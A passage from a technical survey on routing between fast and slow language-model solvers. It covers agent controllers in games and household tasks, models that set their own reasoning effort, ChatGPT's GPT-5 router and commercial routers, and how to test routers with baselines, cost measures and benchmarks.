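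When it takes over, LoopRoute's language model takes up to two actions and sees the result of the first before choosing the second. Yu and colleagues tried takeovers of one, two and three actions on 60 extra tasks. The agent completed 52, 53 and 50 of them, differences too small to mean much. The number of requests varied more, at 899, 833 and 910. The language model took over 887 times with one action and 412 times with two, which suggests that a single step often left the agent close to the same loop.

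None of these systems checks that the trouble is over before returning control. In the seven ALFWorld tasks that LoopRoute failed with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the language model took control 8 to 13 times. Yu and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had failed to find a way forward or Jev had undone its progress. A controller could tell these cases apart by returning control only after the state has changed in a way that helps reach the goal, which would require a way to measure progress.

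### When the world keeps moving

In the settings discussed so far, the environment waits for each answer. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) defines a real-time environment as one that advances at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has finished reasoning. If the answer is late, the environment applies a null action. *ROAR* (2026) tests agents in shooter games that run this way. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the previous command stays active until a new one arrives, so Mario may keep running towards an enemy while a model decides whether to jump.

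The deferral rule still applies, but the harm from a slow call now depends on when the agent makes it and what the agent does while it waits. A ten-second delay that is harmless in an empty corridor may cause a collision in front of a car. A fast solver that keeps the agent safe during the wait makes slow calls less risky, even if it rarely makes progress itself.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, tested language models on a cooperative cooking game in which two players prepare burgers while beef burns and orders expire. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly but scored almost nothing, and the reasoning models scored poorly because they were slow. Every language model did worse than a *finite-state machine*, which follows hand-written rules for choosing an action in each situation.

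DPT-Agent keeps a state machine as its fast solver and runs language models beside it. One process infers the partner's habits from the moves so far, and another writes guidelines from the score and the history. A third turns both into short pieces of code that change the state machine's rules. The state machine always has a next action, so the agent never has to wait for a language model.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested DPT-Agent with 17 language models, pairing it with simple rule-based partners. Its average score was 46.6, compared with 11.8 for ReAct and 15.5 for Reflexion, two common agent designs. The slowest models gained a lot. With o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort, DPT-Agent scored 55, while ReAct scored −43 because missed orders lose points.

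In games with 68 students, the researchers gave ReAct and Reflexion a state machine too. On one kitchen layout, DPT-Agent scored 111.5 and ReAct 99.0, a difference of only about one standard error. On the other, DPT-Agent was clearly ahead, scoring 160.6 against 119.7 for the better of the other two. Much of DPT-Agent's earlier advantage therefore probably came simply from having a state machine. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DPT-Agent does not consistently beat the plain state machine. Slow models update the rules late, and weaker ones write faulty code that the system cannot verify.

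### How unfinished reasoning can still be useful

A slow solver that runs in the background may need several game steps to finish a plan, and the plan may be out of date by then. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) deal with this by letting the fast solver use the slow one's unfinished reasoning. Their system, AgileThinker, uses DeepSeek V3 as the fast solver and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as the slow one.

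Wen and colleagues measure time in tokens so that hardware speed doesn't affect the result. Suppose each turn of the game lasts 8,000 tokens. R1 starts from the current state and reasons for as many turns as it needs. In each turn, V3 starts when 2,000 tokens remain. It receives the latest state, everything R1 has written so far and the turn on which R1 started, then chooses a move. Its prompt describes R1's text as guidance that may be out of date. Starting V3 later gives it more of R1's reasoning, but starting it too late cuts off its answer. The best allowance for V3 was about 5,000 tokens in one game and 2,000 in the other two, close to the longest answer it needed in each.

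The three games are crossing a road with moving cars, steering a snake towards food that soon disappears, and cooking with a partner. The table averages their scores at medium difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the "R1 writing a program" column, R1 writes code that then picks each move.

| Tokens per game step | V3 alone | R1 alone | R1 writing a program | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
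| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.58 |

R1 alone does best when the game is slow and fails when it speeds up. In one game, the snake kept moving while R1 reasoned, so the finished plan steered it into a wall. AgileThinker's score falls much more slowly because V3 can adapt R1's reasoning to the current state. In the same example, R1 had already worked out that eating the nearest food would trap the snake. That was still true several steps later, and V3 used it to choose a safer route.

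AgileThinker scored lower than one of its solvers alone in some settings, although Wen and colleagues describe it as consistently better than either. On the snake game, V3 alone scored 0.48 at the fastest pace and AgileThinker 0.42. At the slowest, R1 alone scored 0.96 and AgileThinker 0.83. Like other systems that run both solvers in parallel, AgileThinker saves time but not money.

The real-time test also used a slow world. Each step lasted six minutes, enough for DeepSeek to generate about 8,000 tokens at 0.047 seconds per token. AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89 in the three games, ahead of both solvers alone. DeepSeek can generate only about ten tokens in half a second, so this version could not play a fast game. The method also needs access to the slow model's reasoning, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not provide. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the fast solver could use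 only finished plans. At 4,000 tokens per step, that pair scored 0.26 on the road game, better than the 0.12 and 0.05 its two solvers scored alone.

Other designs divide the time differently. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), a single language model plays the video game Doom, reasoning about strategy in the background while it is prompted for an action on every frame. In *The World Won't Wait*, a slow model studies the fast model's failures between attempts and writes guidance for the next one. Its guidance never arrives late, but it can't help with surprises during play. Robot policies such as NVIDIA's GR00T N1 run their slow part at a fixed rate, as Bailo notes. This needs no trigger and limits how old a plan can get, though some calls will come when the robot doesn't need them.

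### Calling the slow solver while Doom keeps running

Bailo's own design, System Switch, calls the slow solver only when a trigger fires and lets the game run on meanwhile. In the live games, Laya chose a command every half second of play, and the reasoning model Qwen3.6 received the current picture, the game state and the recent history. Any of five triggers could call Qwen3.6:

- *unsure*: Laya's confidence stayed below a threshold for three decisions in a row
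- *stuck*: the player hardly moved for five seconds with no enemy in sight
- *blocked*: the game could not carry out three of the last six commands
- *loop*: at least 80% of the commands in the last 15 seconds were the same
- *novelty*: the player entered no new part of the map for 15 seconds

Bailo tested 11 versions of the system on the same three random seeds, for a total of 33 three-minute games. He also ran a control in which the same triggers issued a fixed command, "explore", instead of calling Qwen3.6. In the versions marked "committed", the agent kept to a plan until the plan finished or failed, the player suddenly lost a lot of health, or 45 seconds passed. The table shows averages per game for the main versions, using two releases of Laya.

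| Fast solver | After a trigger | Map cells visited | Doors opened | Deaths | Decisions under a plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, typed-decisions | Laya continues alone | 77 | 5.3 | 0.7 | none |
| Laya, typed-decisions | Qwen3.6, not committed | 61 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 7% |
| Laya, typed-decisions | Qwen3.6, committed | 83 | 8.0 | 1.3 | 26% |
| Laya, typed-decisions | fixed "explore", committed | 83 | 9.7 | 2.7 | 77% |
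| Laya, base | Laya continues alone | 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | none |
| Laya, base | Qwen3.6, committed | 66 | 8.7 | 0.7 | 32% |
| Laya, base | fixed "explore", committed | 81 | 9.0 | 3.7 | 79% |

No version reached the exit. With Qwen3.6 and commitment, the typed-decisions Laya visited only slightly more of the map than it did alone. The base Laya stood still throughout the game when it played alone, but it moved when given either kind of plan. Low confidence triggered 17 of its 28 calls to Qwen3.6, so confidence can be a useful signal of trouble in a live game. The typed-decisions Laya visited 83 cells per game with the four progress triggers and 66 with confidence alone, but three games per version are too few to rank them.

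The fixed rule covered at least as much ground as Qwen3.6, so most of the gain in exploration came from sticking to a plan. There were fewer deaths with Qwen3.6's plans, 6 in six games compared with 19 under the fixed rule. Bailo warns that differences in deaths may be noise. Even a real difference may not be due to better plans. The fixed rule acts immediately and controlled over three quarters of the decisions, while Qwen3.6 controlled about a quarter to a third, so Laya was free to fight for most of the game when Qwen3.6 was the slow solver. Delaying the fixed command by as long as Qwen3.6 takes to answer would show whether the content of Qwen3.6's plans reduces deaths.

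Qwen3.6's plans often failed at doors. In three versions, all 25 failed plans had run into a closed door, and the game's report included a suggestion to open it. Qwen3.6 chose to do so in only one case. In 17 cases it concluded that the player needed a key, because Bailo's notes on the game mentioned locked doors. The game state showed only that a door was closed, so Qwen3.6 could not check whether it was locked.

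Its answers were also late. In the committed versions, a plan typically began from a picture 9 to 29 seconds old, and Laya made 18 to 58 decisions in that time. Without commitment and the notes, the picture was typically 4 seconds old, but the plans lasted only about a second. If the controller asks for a new plan as soon as the last one ends, and each plan arrives after L seconds and lasts D seconds, plans can control at most D/(D + L) of the game. With a delay of 4 seconds and plans of 1 second, that is 20%. With a delay of 9 seconds and plans of 28 seconds, about as long as the committed plans lasted in Bailo's earlier trial games, it is 76%.

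A longer plan also relies on older information by the time it ends. After a 9-second delay and 28 seconds of play, the agent is acting on observations from 37 seconds ago. The slow solver should therefore make choices that stay valid for that long, such as which part of the map to search, and leave the fast solver to choose targets. "Explore" never goes out of date, which may be why the fixed rule did so well. An enemy can make any plan obsolete in a second, so the agent also needs a quick way to drop it, such as Bailo's rule that a sudden loss of health returns control to Laya.

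## Is a separate controller better than one model that sets its own effort?

Nearly every system so far has kept its controller separate from its solvers. The alternative is one language model that can either answer directly or write out a long chain of thought first. In the simplest version, the person or program calling the model chooses between the two through a setting. *Exstill* (Wei et al., 2026) describes several such settings. OpenAI's reasoning models accept an effort level from none to max, Google's Gemini models have a thinking level, and open models offer a similar control that often defaults to its highest position. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, so more effort costs more. The setting can also change scores substantially. A 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scores 55.9 on graduate-level science questions with thinking on and 41.7 with it off.

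A caller usually picks one effort level for many requests, so the setting is a crude controller. A more ambitious approach lets the model decide how long to reason on each problem or step, which requires training it to choose well.

### How a model learns to choose

Huawei's Pangu Team (2025), in *Pangu Embedded*, used examples to teach a 7-billion-parameter model when to reason at length. After first training the model to reason at length, the team had language models rate maths questions from 1 to 5 on both the amount of calculation and the number of reasoning steps. Questions that scored 2 or less on both counted as easy. The team then fine-tuned the model on about 300,000 short correct answers to easy questions and about 300,000 correct answers with a long block of reasoning to the others. The model learns to open a reasoning block after some questions and not others, without a separate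 routing step.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the adaptive model reasoned at length on 14.56% of questions. Its answers averaged 325 tokens, compared with 2,721 for the original model, while accuracy fell slightly from 95.98% to 95.39%. On the harder MATH500 set, it used 11% fewer tokens, with accuracy again almost unchanged. The GSM8K figures slightly overstate the saving because each average excludes the longest 5% of answers. That removes about a third of the adaptive model's long answers but only a twentieth of the original model's. If the adaptive model's long answers were as long as the original model's, they alone would add 396 tokens to its average, and the saving would still be large.

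The team also compared one model that had both modes with two models that each learned a single mode. Averaged over five benchmarks, the combined model scored 78.0 in slow mode and 53.0 in fast mode, while the single-mode models scored 78.3 and 52.2. A model that learned both modes at once, instead of one after the other, scored about ten points lower in slow mode and five lower in fast mode.

Other hybrid models separate their modes less completely. In tests for *Path-Lock Expert* (2026), an off-the-shelf hybrid model with its reasoning switched off still wrote longer answers than an ordinary instruction-tuned model, so its fast mode used more computation than expected. Some of the self-questioning from its reasoning mode also appeared in those answers.

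*Think Fast and Slow* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) moves the choice of how much to think to each step of an agent's task. An agent looking for a thermometer has to plan which rooms to search, but it doesn't need to plan before walking through a door it has just opened. The system, CogRouter, has four levels of thought. At level 1 the agent acts at once. At level 2 it first describes its situation and the available actions, at level 3 it adds its goal and a reflection on earlier actions, and at level 4 it predicts the results of several candidate actions.

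Yang and colleagues started training from successful runs by GPT-4o. At each step, they picked a level at random and had GPT-4o write thoughts of that depth leading to the action it had taken, so that the student model began with no bias toward any level. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the model rewrote its thoughts for every step of each successful run at all four levels, keeping the action fixed. A level received more credit if its thoughts made the action more probable.

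The formula divides the differences in probability by their spread, so a tiny advantage counts as much as a large one. If the four levels' probabilities are evenly spaced, the best level gets about four fifths of the credit, however small the gaps are. Although the reward has no term for length, the model learned to think briefly because deeper thought often didn't raise the probability it gave to an action that worked.

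With Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, CogRouter completed 82.3% of tasks, averaged over ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, using 1,641 tokens per task. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the same base model reached 68.3% with 4,367 tokens. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave every step of a run the same credit, and runs with more thought succeeded more often, so the model came to use level 4 on about 77% of its ALFWorld steps. CogRouter used level 4 on 12% of them and level 1 on 55%. It also beat OpenAI's o3 by 18 points, but that shows little about self-regulation, because CogRouter had trained on thousands of tasks from the two environments and o3 had not.

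Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, built agents that search the web, read pages and run Python code. On each turn the model writes down whether to make a new plan, continue the old one or act without planning. A plan lists proposed actions and the state the model expects after each. Deng and colleagues took their examples from the reasoning of another model, DeepSeek-V3.2. An annotating model marked the steps that needed a plan and wrote the plans.

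The 30-billion-parameter agent averaged 71.3% on 11 benchmarks and used 25.8% to 95.3% fewer reasoning tokens than strong agents of similar size. But the paper's ablation suggests that choosing when to plan explains little of this. Before reinforcement learning, the agent used 4,925 tokens and scored 66.6%, while a version that couldn't skip planning used 5,451 tokens and scored 65.2%, a score difference well within chance. A version that learned from DeepSeek's original reasoning, with no marked decisions or plans, used only 3,844 tokens and scored 65.3%. The finished agent skipped planning on only 13.6% of its turns.

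### Comparing the two designs directly

*HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, comparing three designs on the same models. In the first, a prompt invites the model to set its own depth as it answers. In the second, a separate call to the same model judges the question's difficulty and picks a mode before the model answers. The third starts without thinking and escalates when the model's output becomes uncertain. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B without extra training on 1,261 questions in maths, science and code. The counts and token averages come from the scores on each benchmark, because the paper's overall accuracies are ten points lower than those scores imply.

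| Design | Correct answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Always think | 676 | 13,900 |
| Never think | 735 | 3,500 |
| Model sets its own depth | 734 | 9,800 |
| Separate call picks the mode | 711 | 11,600 |
| Start fast, escalate when uncertain | 743 | 17,500 |

The single model beat the separate call on both counts, but never thinking did just as well with about a third of the tokens. Choosing when to think is of little use if thinking doesn't help, and a length limit may be one reason it didn't. According to *DART* (2026), a model with a tight limit can reach it before finishing its reasoning and never write an answer, which makes "always think" look worse than it is.

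Two of the other models make a better test, because always thinking beat the quickest mode by 12 points for gpt-oss-20B and by 25 for Seed-OSS-36B. The baseline is a random mix of the two modes that uses the same number of tokens. When the models set their own depth, they beat this baseline by about 6 and 5 points, respectively, while the separate call didn't beat it. This is the best evidence for the single model, although its prompt was also worded differently from the others.

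Reinforcement learning on Qwen3.5-9B cut the separate router's token use by 65% and the self-regulating model's by 31%, while accuracy stayed within a point or two. However, the trained router used about as many tokens as the model that never thinks, so it may have learned to choose the fast mode almost every time.

The test also leaves out the main strengths of both designs. Its router is the same model called twice, so the test can't measure the benefit of combining different solvers. Its questions need only a single answer, so it can't measure the benefit of keeping context through a long task either. Nobody seems to have compared a cascade of different models with one model that sets its own effort on the same long tasks at the same cost.

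### The case for each design

A separate controller is easier to inspect and adjust. An operator can log each decision and its score, and move the threshold without retraining a language model. A separate controller can also combine solvers of different kinds, such as the language model and the symbolic planner in Plan-SOFAI. A single model would have to call the planner as a tool, much as Deng and colleagues' agents call Python.

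Separate solvers also have a price advantage. A large model at low effort writes fewer tokens, but every token still runs through the whole network. If it costs ten times as much per token as a small model, a 300-token answer from it costs ten times as much, even with no reasoning.

The claim that a controller can be replaced on its own is only partly true, because a trained controller becomes outdated when the models it routes to change. The router in *DART* avoids this because it needs no training. It has the model write a few quick drafts and treats the question as easy if they agree. Replacing one part is even harder in a design like *A²FM* (2025), where the model's internal router and three modes (instant, reasoning and tool use) are trained together.

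A single model has already read the conversation when it reaches a hard step, while a separate slow solver has to read it again and depends on what the controller passes along. The single model can also adjust its effort partway through, reasoning briefly at first and more after an unexpected result. It has no second component whose failure can spoil a good answer.

The weakness of a model that sets its own effort is that it has to judge how hard each question is. If it misses a trap in a question, it will probably also think the question is easy. Its choices can also be hard to audit, although CogRouter partly solves this by writing down the chosen level at every step.

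A system can also combine the two designs by having a controller treat each effort level of one model as a separate solver. This provides a cheaper mode without a second model, but the price per token stays the same at every effort level.

### What became of ChatGPT's router

OpenAI used a separate controller for hundreds of millions of people when it launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025. A router sent most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". It keeps learning from when users switch models, which answers they prefer and how often answers prove correct. OpenAI intended the router to be temporary from the start, and announced in *Introducing GPT-5* that it planned to merge everything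 into a single model in the near future.

Fortune (2025) reported that developers complained of degraded performance from GPT-5 and that many critics blamed its router, whose existence surprised users who had thought GPT-5 was one model. That month the company added a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected most people to want Auto.

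In December 2025 OpenAI went further and stopped automatically switching users of its free and cheapest paid plans to the reasoning model. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interprets this as a way to cut costs, and the deferral rule explains why it would save money. These users already got the fast model by default, so the router could only add slow calls. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should instead have taught users that a slower answer is often better.

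Subscribers kept automatic switching for longer. A March 2026 notice from OpenAI, copied in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026), made Instant, Thinking and Pro the main choices and moved Auto to a settings menu. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), subscribers were using GPT-6 Sol in ordinary chats and free users GPT-6 Luna, with reasoning settings from Instant to Extra High. The Pro setting uses a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Much of what a router would have decided now depends on a person's subscription, and the person sets the effort. GPT-6 can also start answering while it is still thinking and add findings later, which shortens the wait without the user choosing a mode.

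### Routers for developers

Other companies sell routing to software developers. In October 2026 the internet company Cloudflare released Auto Router, which picks a model for each request. A classifier scores the request for complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that in Cloudflare's own benchmark the router's success rate was ten percentage points lower than Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost.

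That is a good bargain only if the router saves more than the lost successes are worth. Suppose a task costs $3 with Opus and $1 with the router. Over ten tasks, the router saves $20 but solves one fewer, so it is worth using only if a success is worth less than $20. If a programmer paid $60 an hour needs more than 20 minutes to notice and repair the failure, the repair costs more than the router saved.

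A cheap model can also cost more even before counting repairs. Zhang and colleagues, whose controller picks a small or a large model at each step, found tasks on which the small model alone cost more than the large one because it kept making long, useless attempts. Comparing the cost per completed task, including repairs, instead of the cost per request accounts for this.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026) independently tested six commercial routers, not including Cloudflare's, in 14 settings on 800 questions. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, at the same average cost, and one fell more than 10 points short. Most sent nearly all questions from one source to the same model, regardless of difficulty, and many spread their traffic over models that were poor value. The test used single questions,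 so a router might do better or worse inside a long agent task.

*RouterArena* (2025) ranked OpenAI's router seventh among the routers it compared because the router could choose only from a restricted set of models.

### Complaints and replies

The most common complaint about ChatGPT's router was that people couldn't see its choices and suspected it of steering them to cheap models. The suspicion is reasonable when subscribers pay a flat fee, because the company pays for every slow call and users are the ones who get the bad answers. OpenAI responded by showing which model had answered, which lets users notice a poor choice but not prevent it. Users have the same reason to suspect a single model with a hidden reasoning budget.

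Quality also varied between turns. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that routing happens message by message and that a switch away from the default model is temporary (quoted in Willison, 2025). Consecutive answers can therefore come from models of different ability. Keeping one model for the whole conversation would fix this, but it would either give up most of the saving or leave hard questions with the weak model.

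Stakes are the hardest thing to judge. A classifier that reads only the current request can detect a mention of a medical dose, but not that "run it again" refers to a script that deletes customer records. InfoQ reports that practitioners asked how Cloudflare's judgement of stakes would work in a long agent session. Scoring each request's dependence on context is a partial solution, because the router can then send requests it can't assess in isolation to a strong model. A single model that has read the whole session is better placed to judge stakes. But neither design can detect stakes that nobody has written down, so the user needs a way to demand more care. GPT-5's router accepted such requests in ordinary words.

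### What falling prices do to the savings

If all prices fall by the same factor, routing still saves the same percentage, but the absolute saving shrinks. In the earlier worked example with overlapping errors, the cascade was the best choice when a correct answer was worth between about 46 and 335 units. After a tenfold fall in prices, that range becomes 4.6 to 33.5 of the old units. If a correct answer is worth 100 old units, the cascade was the best choice before the fall, and sending everything to the slow solver is the best choice after it. Routing remains useful for less valuable answers, which people tend to need in larger numbers.

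Making only the fast solver cheaper would save little in that example. The cascade costs 8.6 units per problem, and 7.6 of those go to slow calls, so even a free fast solver would save only one more unit.

Better cheap models do more to weaken the case for routing, because they shrink the gap in ability that a router exploits. Wang and colleagues built a two-model router that sent harder questions to the stronger model, yet it did no better than random choice. They conclude that routing adds little when the two models are well chosen. New releases also make a router's list of models out of date. One product that Wang and colleagues tested could save money only by using Claude Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5, and by August 2026 neither was among the best models for its price.

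Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of maintaining a router, which may exceed the savings for a company that spends little on models. They also don't make the slow solver faster, so an agent in a fast game will still need a quick solver.

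## How should a routed system be tested?

A routed system can score well for reasons unrelated to its controller. The fast solver may be good enough alone, the slow solver may improve whatever it receives, or a checker may be catching the errors. To credit the controller, a tester needs a baseline for each explanation, run on the same problems with the same models.

### Which baselines does a claim have to beat?

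A routed system should first be compared with two baselines, *always fast* and *always slow*, which use the same solver for every problem. If the system is less accurate than one of these baselines and also uses more resources, its controller is not useful. Each solver should run at its best setting. Labiosa and Hanna ran their planner at three plan lengths, and the best length differed between environments. If a router chooses among many models, the equivalent baseline is the *best single model*, the one with the highest average score over the whole test.

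Comparing the controller with *random deferral* at the same rate tests whether it picks the right problems. For single questions, the expected accuracy of random deferral can be calculated from the two solvers' scores and the deferral rate. This calculation fails for tasks with many steps, as ReDAct's strong random baseline showed, because one good step changes every later one. Testers therefore have to run random deferral on these tasks, and each random takeover should last as long as the controller's takeovers do.

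A controller can beat random deferral just by recognising types of problem. To account for this, *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, which sends every question in a dataset to the model that does best on that dataset. A router that only matches this baseline has learned to tell mathematics from code, but not to make finer distinctions.

A *fixed rule behind the same trigger* keeps the controller's decision about when to interrupt but replaces the slow solver with a simple action. If the full system does no better than this rule, its benefit comes from the interruption, not the slow solver's reasoning. Bailo used the command "explore" as the simple action. Yu and colleagues similarly replaced a repeated action with Jev's next choice.

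If the system has a checker, the slow solver should get the same checker and retries. Otherwise the comparison measures the value of checking, as it did in SOFAI-LM.

The gap in accuracy between the *perfect selector* and the better solver is the most that any controller could gain. Measuring it requires running both solvers on every problem, and with many models the perfect selector's accuracy can overstate what a controller could achieve. Suppose 20 models all guess independently on a question with four options. The chance that at least one of them is right is 1 − 0.75²⁰, or 99.7%, so the perfect selector almost always gets credit for the question even though every model is guessing. Running each model several times and selecting the one with the highest success rate on each question would remove most of this luck.

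### Counting the cost

Systems can rank differently on time, tokens and money. On a test of tool use, Li and colleagues found two models with similar accuracy and price, but estimated that one took 262.1 seconds and the other 32.4. Token counts are misleading when one solver costs ten times as much per token as the other. *RouterArena* therefore calculates the cost of an answer by multiplying the number of tokens used by the provider's price per token for that model.

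The total should include every call the system makes, not only the one that produced the final answer. If a loop allows 15 fast attempts at 1 unit each and then a slow call at 20, a problem that reaches the slow call uses 35 units, plus 15 checks. Counting only the final call would give 20.

The total should also include what the controller itself uses. Most of the routers in *RouterArena* took under 100 milliseconds to choose a model on a single GPU, but two took much longer because they sent each question to an outside service first. Collecting training labels adds to the total as well. Running both solvers from the worked example on 2,000 problems uses 42,000 units, so a cascade that saves 11.4 units per problem must handle about 3,700 problems to make up for it. Whenever a solver is replaced, new labels have to be collected, which adds to the total again.

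Averages can hide the slow cases. Suppose the fast solver in that example takes 1 second, the slow one takes 20, and the controller defers 38% of problems. The average wait is 8.6 seconds, less than half the slow solver's time. The median user waits 1 second, but 38% of users wait 21, a second longer than they would have without a router. The same thing happened in the SOFAI grid, where a trip in the best-performing version took about 70 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 187. Times can't be negative, so a spread that large means a few trips took many times the average. The median and 95th percentile would describe such a system better, as would the share of problems that miss the deadline, if there is one.

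### Putting quality and cost together

*RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) describes a router by a curve of average quality against average cost. Most routers have a setting, such as a confidence threshold, that trades cost for quality, and each value of the setting gives one point. A system can also reach any point on the line between two others by choosing between them at random. Only the upper edge of all these points matters, because any point below it has lower quality at the same cost.

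The same construction gives a baseline, which Hu and colleagues call the *Zero router*. It assigns questions to the available models at random, in the best proportions for a given budget. With the solvers from the worked example, a Zero router that uses 8.6 units per problem sends 40% of problems to the slow solver and gets 78% right. Wang and colleagues used a baseline of this kind to test the commercial routers.

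To reduce a curve to one number, Hu and colleagues take its average height over a range of costs, which they call AIQ, for average improvement in quality:

AIQ = (area under the curve from c_min to c_max) / (c_max − c_min)

In the worked example with overlapping errors, the fast solver gets 70% right using 1 unit, the slow one gets 90% using 20, and the controller gets 86.6% using 8.6. Between 1 and 20 units, the Zero router's curve is a straight line from 70% to 90%, so its AIQ is 80%. The controller's curve also passes through its own result at 8.6 units, which gives an AIQ of 84.3%. The perfect selector reaches 91% at 5.2 units and stays there, so its AIQ is 88.7%.

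AIQ depends on the range of budgets it covers. Extending the range from 20 units to 100 cuts the controller's lead over the Zero router from 4.3 points to 0.8, because both curves are flat at 90% over the added budgets. Readers therefore can't compare AIQ values from papers that use different ranges. A router can also have a higher AIQ than another but perform worse at a particular user's budget.

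The *share of the quality gap recovered* applies to a single deferral rate:

(system's accuracy − fast solver's accuracy) / (slow solver's accuracy − fast solver's accuracy)

The controller recovers 16.6 of the 20 points between the fast and slow solvers' scores, or 83%, while deferring 38% of problems. On single questions, random deferral recovers a share equal to the deferral rate, here 38%, which serves as a baseline. The measure is unreliable when the two solvers have similar scores. If the fast solver scores 58% and the slow one 60%, an error of two points in the system's score changes the share recovered by 100 percentage points.

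*Regret* is the value lost compared with the perfect selector, where value is V times accuracy minus cost. Of the three measures, only regret requires choosing V, which is how much a correct answer is worth. The table shows why that choice matters.

| System | Average cost | Accuracy | Share of gap recovered | Regret, V = 100 | Regret, V = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1 | 70% | 0% | 16.8 | 205.8 |
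| Slow solver alone | 20 | 90% | 100% | 15.8 | 24.8 |
| Random deferral of 38% | 8.6 | 77.6% | 38% | 16.8 | 137.4 |
| Controller, deferring 38% | 8.6 | 86.6% | 83% | 7.8 | 47.4 |
| Perfect selector | 5.2 | 91% | 105% | 0 | 0 |

The best real system changes with V, so a tester who doesn't know V can report regret over a range of values.

Averaging ratios can also give a misleading number. Li and colleagues measure a router's gain over the best single model by dividing the router's accuracy by the single model's on each dataset, subtracting one, and averaging over datasets. Suppose the best single model scores 80% on an easy dataset and 5% on a hard one, and a router scores 76% and 10%. The router's average accuracy is half a point higher, but its gain by this formula is 47.5%, because going from 5% to 10% on the hard dataset counts as a 100% gain.

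### What do the public benchmarks contain?

Running many models on every question is expensive, so most routing benchmarks store each model's answers in advance. Testers can then try a new router without calling any of the models. RouterBench, the first large benchmark of this kind, holds 405,467 results from 11 models on 64 tasks, including school mathematics, coding and commonsense questions. In a pilot study, a perfect selector came close to the best accuracy at low cost. It often picked two open models that were right only about half the time, because they were cheap on the questions they got right.

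*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) still computes AIQ on a subset of RouterBench. The strongest models in that subset are GPT-4 and early versions of Claude, so the results reflect the gaps in price and ability between models in 2023.

*RouterArena* contains 8,400 questions in 44 categories based on library subject classes. A question is rated hard if at most four of 42 models answer it correctly, and easy if at least 20 do. The first comparison covered twelve routers, each with its own set of models. Most cost about as much as always using their strongest model. Two saved roughly 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy. Another matched its strongest model's accuracy but cost 378% as much.

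RouterArena's main ranking combines accuracy with the logarithm of cost, which implies a price for each extra correct answer. A router that gets 70% right for $1 per thousand questions ties with one that gets 71.5% right for $2, so the extra dollar buys about 15 more correct answers at about 7 cents each. A router that costs $20 per thousand questions needs 5.7 more points of accuracy to tie with one that costs $10, or about 18 cents per extra correct answer. Users who value a correct answer differently should look at accuracy and cost separately.

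The overall table also needs careful reading. Its printed order doesn't follow the routers' average ranks on up to six scores, which supposedly determine it. The router in fifth place averages 7.17, and six routers below it have better averages. OpenAI's router, in seventh place, is ranked on only one score, where it comes fifth for accuracy and cost. One of the six scores is robustness, the share of questions for which a router picks the same model after the question is reworded. A router that sent every question to one model would score perfectly on this measure.

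Li and colleagues' benchmark covers 21 datasets and 33 models, with 391,645 results. In one half, routers choose among 20 small models of similar size to get the most right answers. In the other, they choose among 13 leading models of different prices. Among the small models, the best routers performed about equally well and came close to the baseline that picks one model per dataset, but they missed most of the questions that only a few models could answer. Two of the best routers picked a correct model for less than a quarter of the 410 test questions that at most three of the 20 models got right.

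Among the leading models, the best router was up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5, the best single model, or up to 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy. Several routers never matched GPT-5. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chooses from its own list of models, so the loss may come from the list as much as from the routing.

The newest benchmarks extend the test beyond single questions of familiar kinds:

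- *TwinRouterBench* (2026) tests routing inside agent tasks. One part gives the router 970 partly finished tasks and asks for the cheapest sufficient class of model, which the designers determined by running cheaper models. The other part runs 500 software repair tasks from start to finish and records the repairs that succeed and the money spent.
- *Learning Agent Routing From Early Experience* (2026) introduces a benchmark for choosing between a light language model and a full agent. It tests each router on familiar questions, on the same questions reworded, and on unfamiliar ones.
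- *LLMRouter* (2026) adds long conversations, time series, images, video and personal preferences to a set of 3,729 ordinary questions.
- *RouterWorld* (2026) records how long each model takes. The median is 11.8 seconds on web, shopping and household tasks and 4.3 seconds on its other tasks, and a small model is often the fastest to give a correct answer.

### Do trained routers beat nearest neighbours?

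A nearest-neighbour router needs almost no training. It stores past questions with each model's result, finds those most similar to a new question, and picks the model that did best on them. Most trained routers do not beat it, although their training should give them an advantage.

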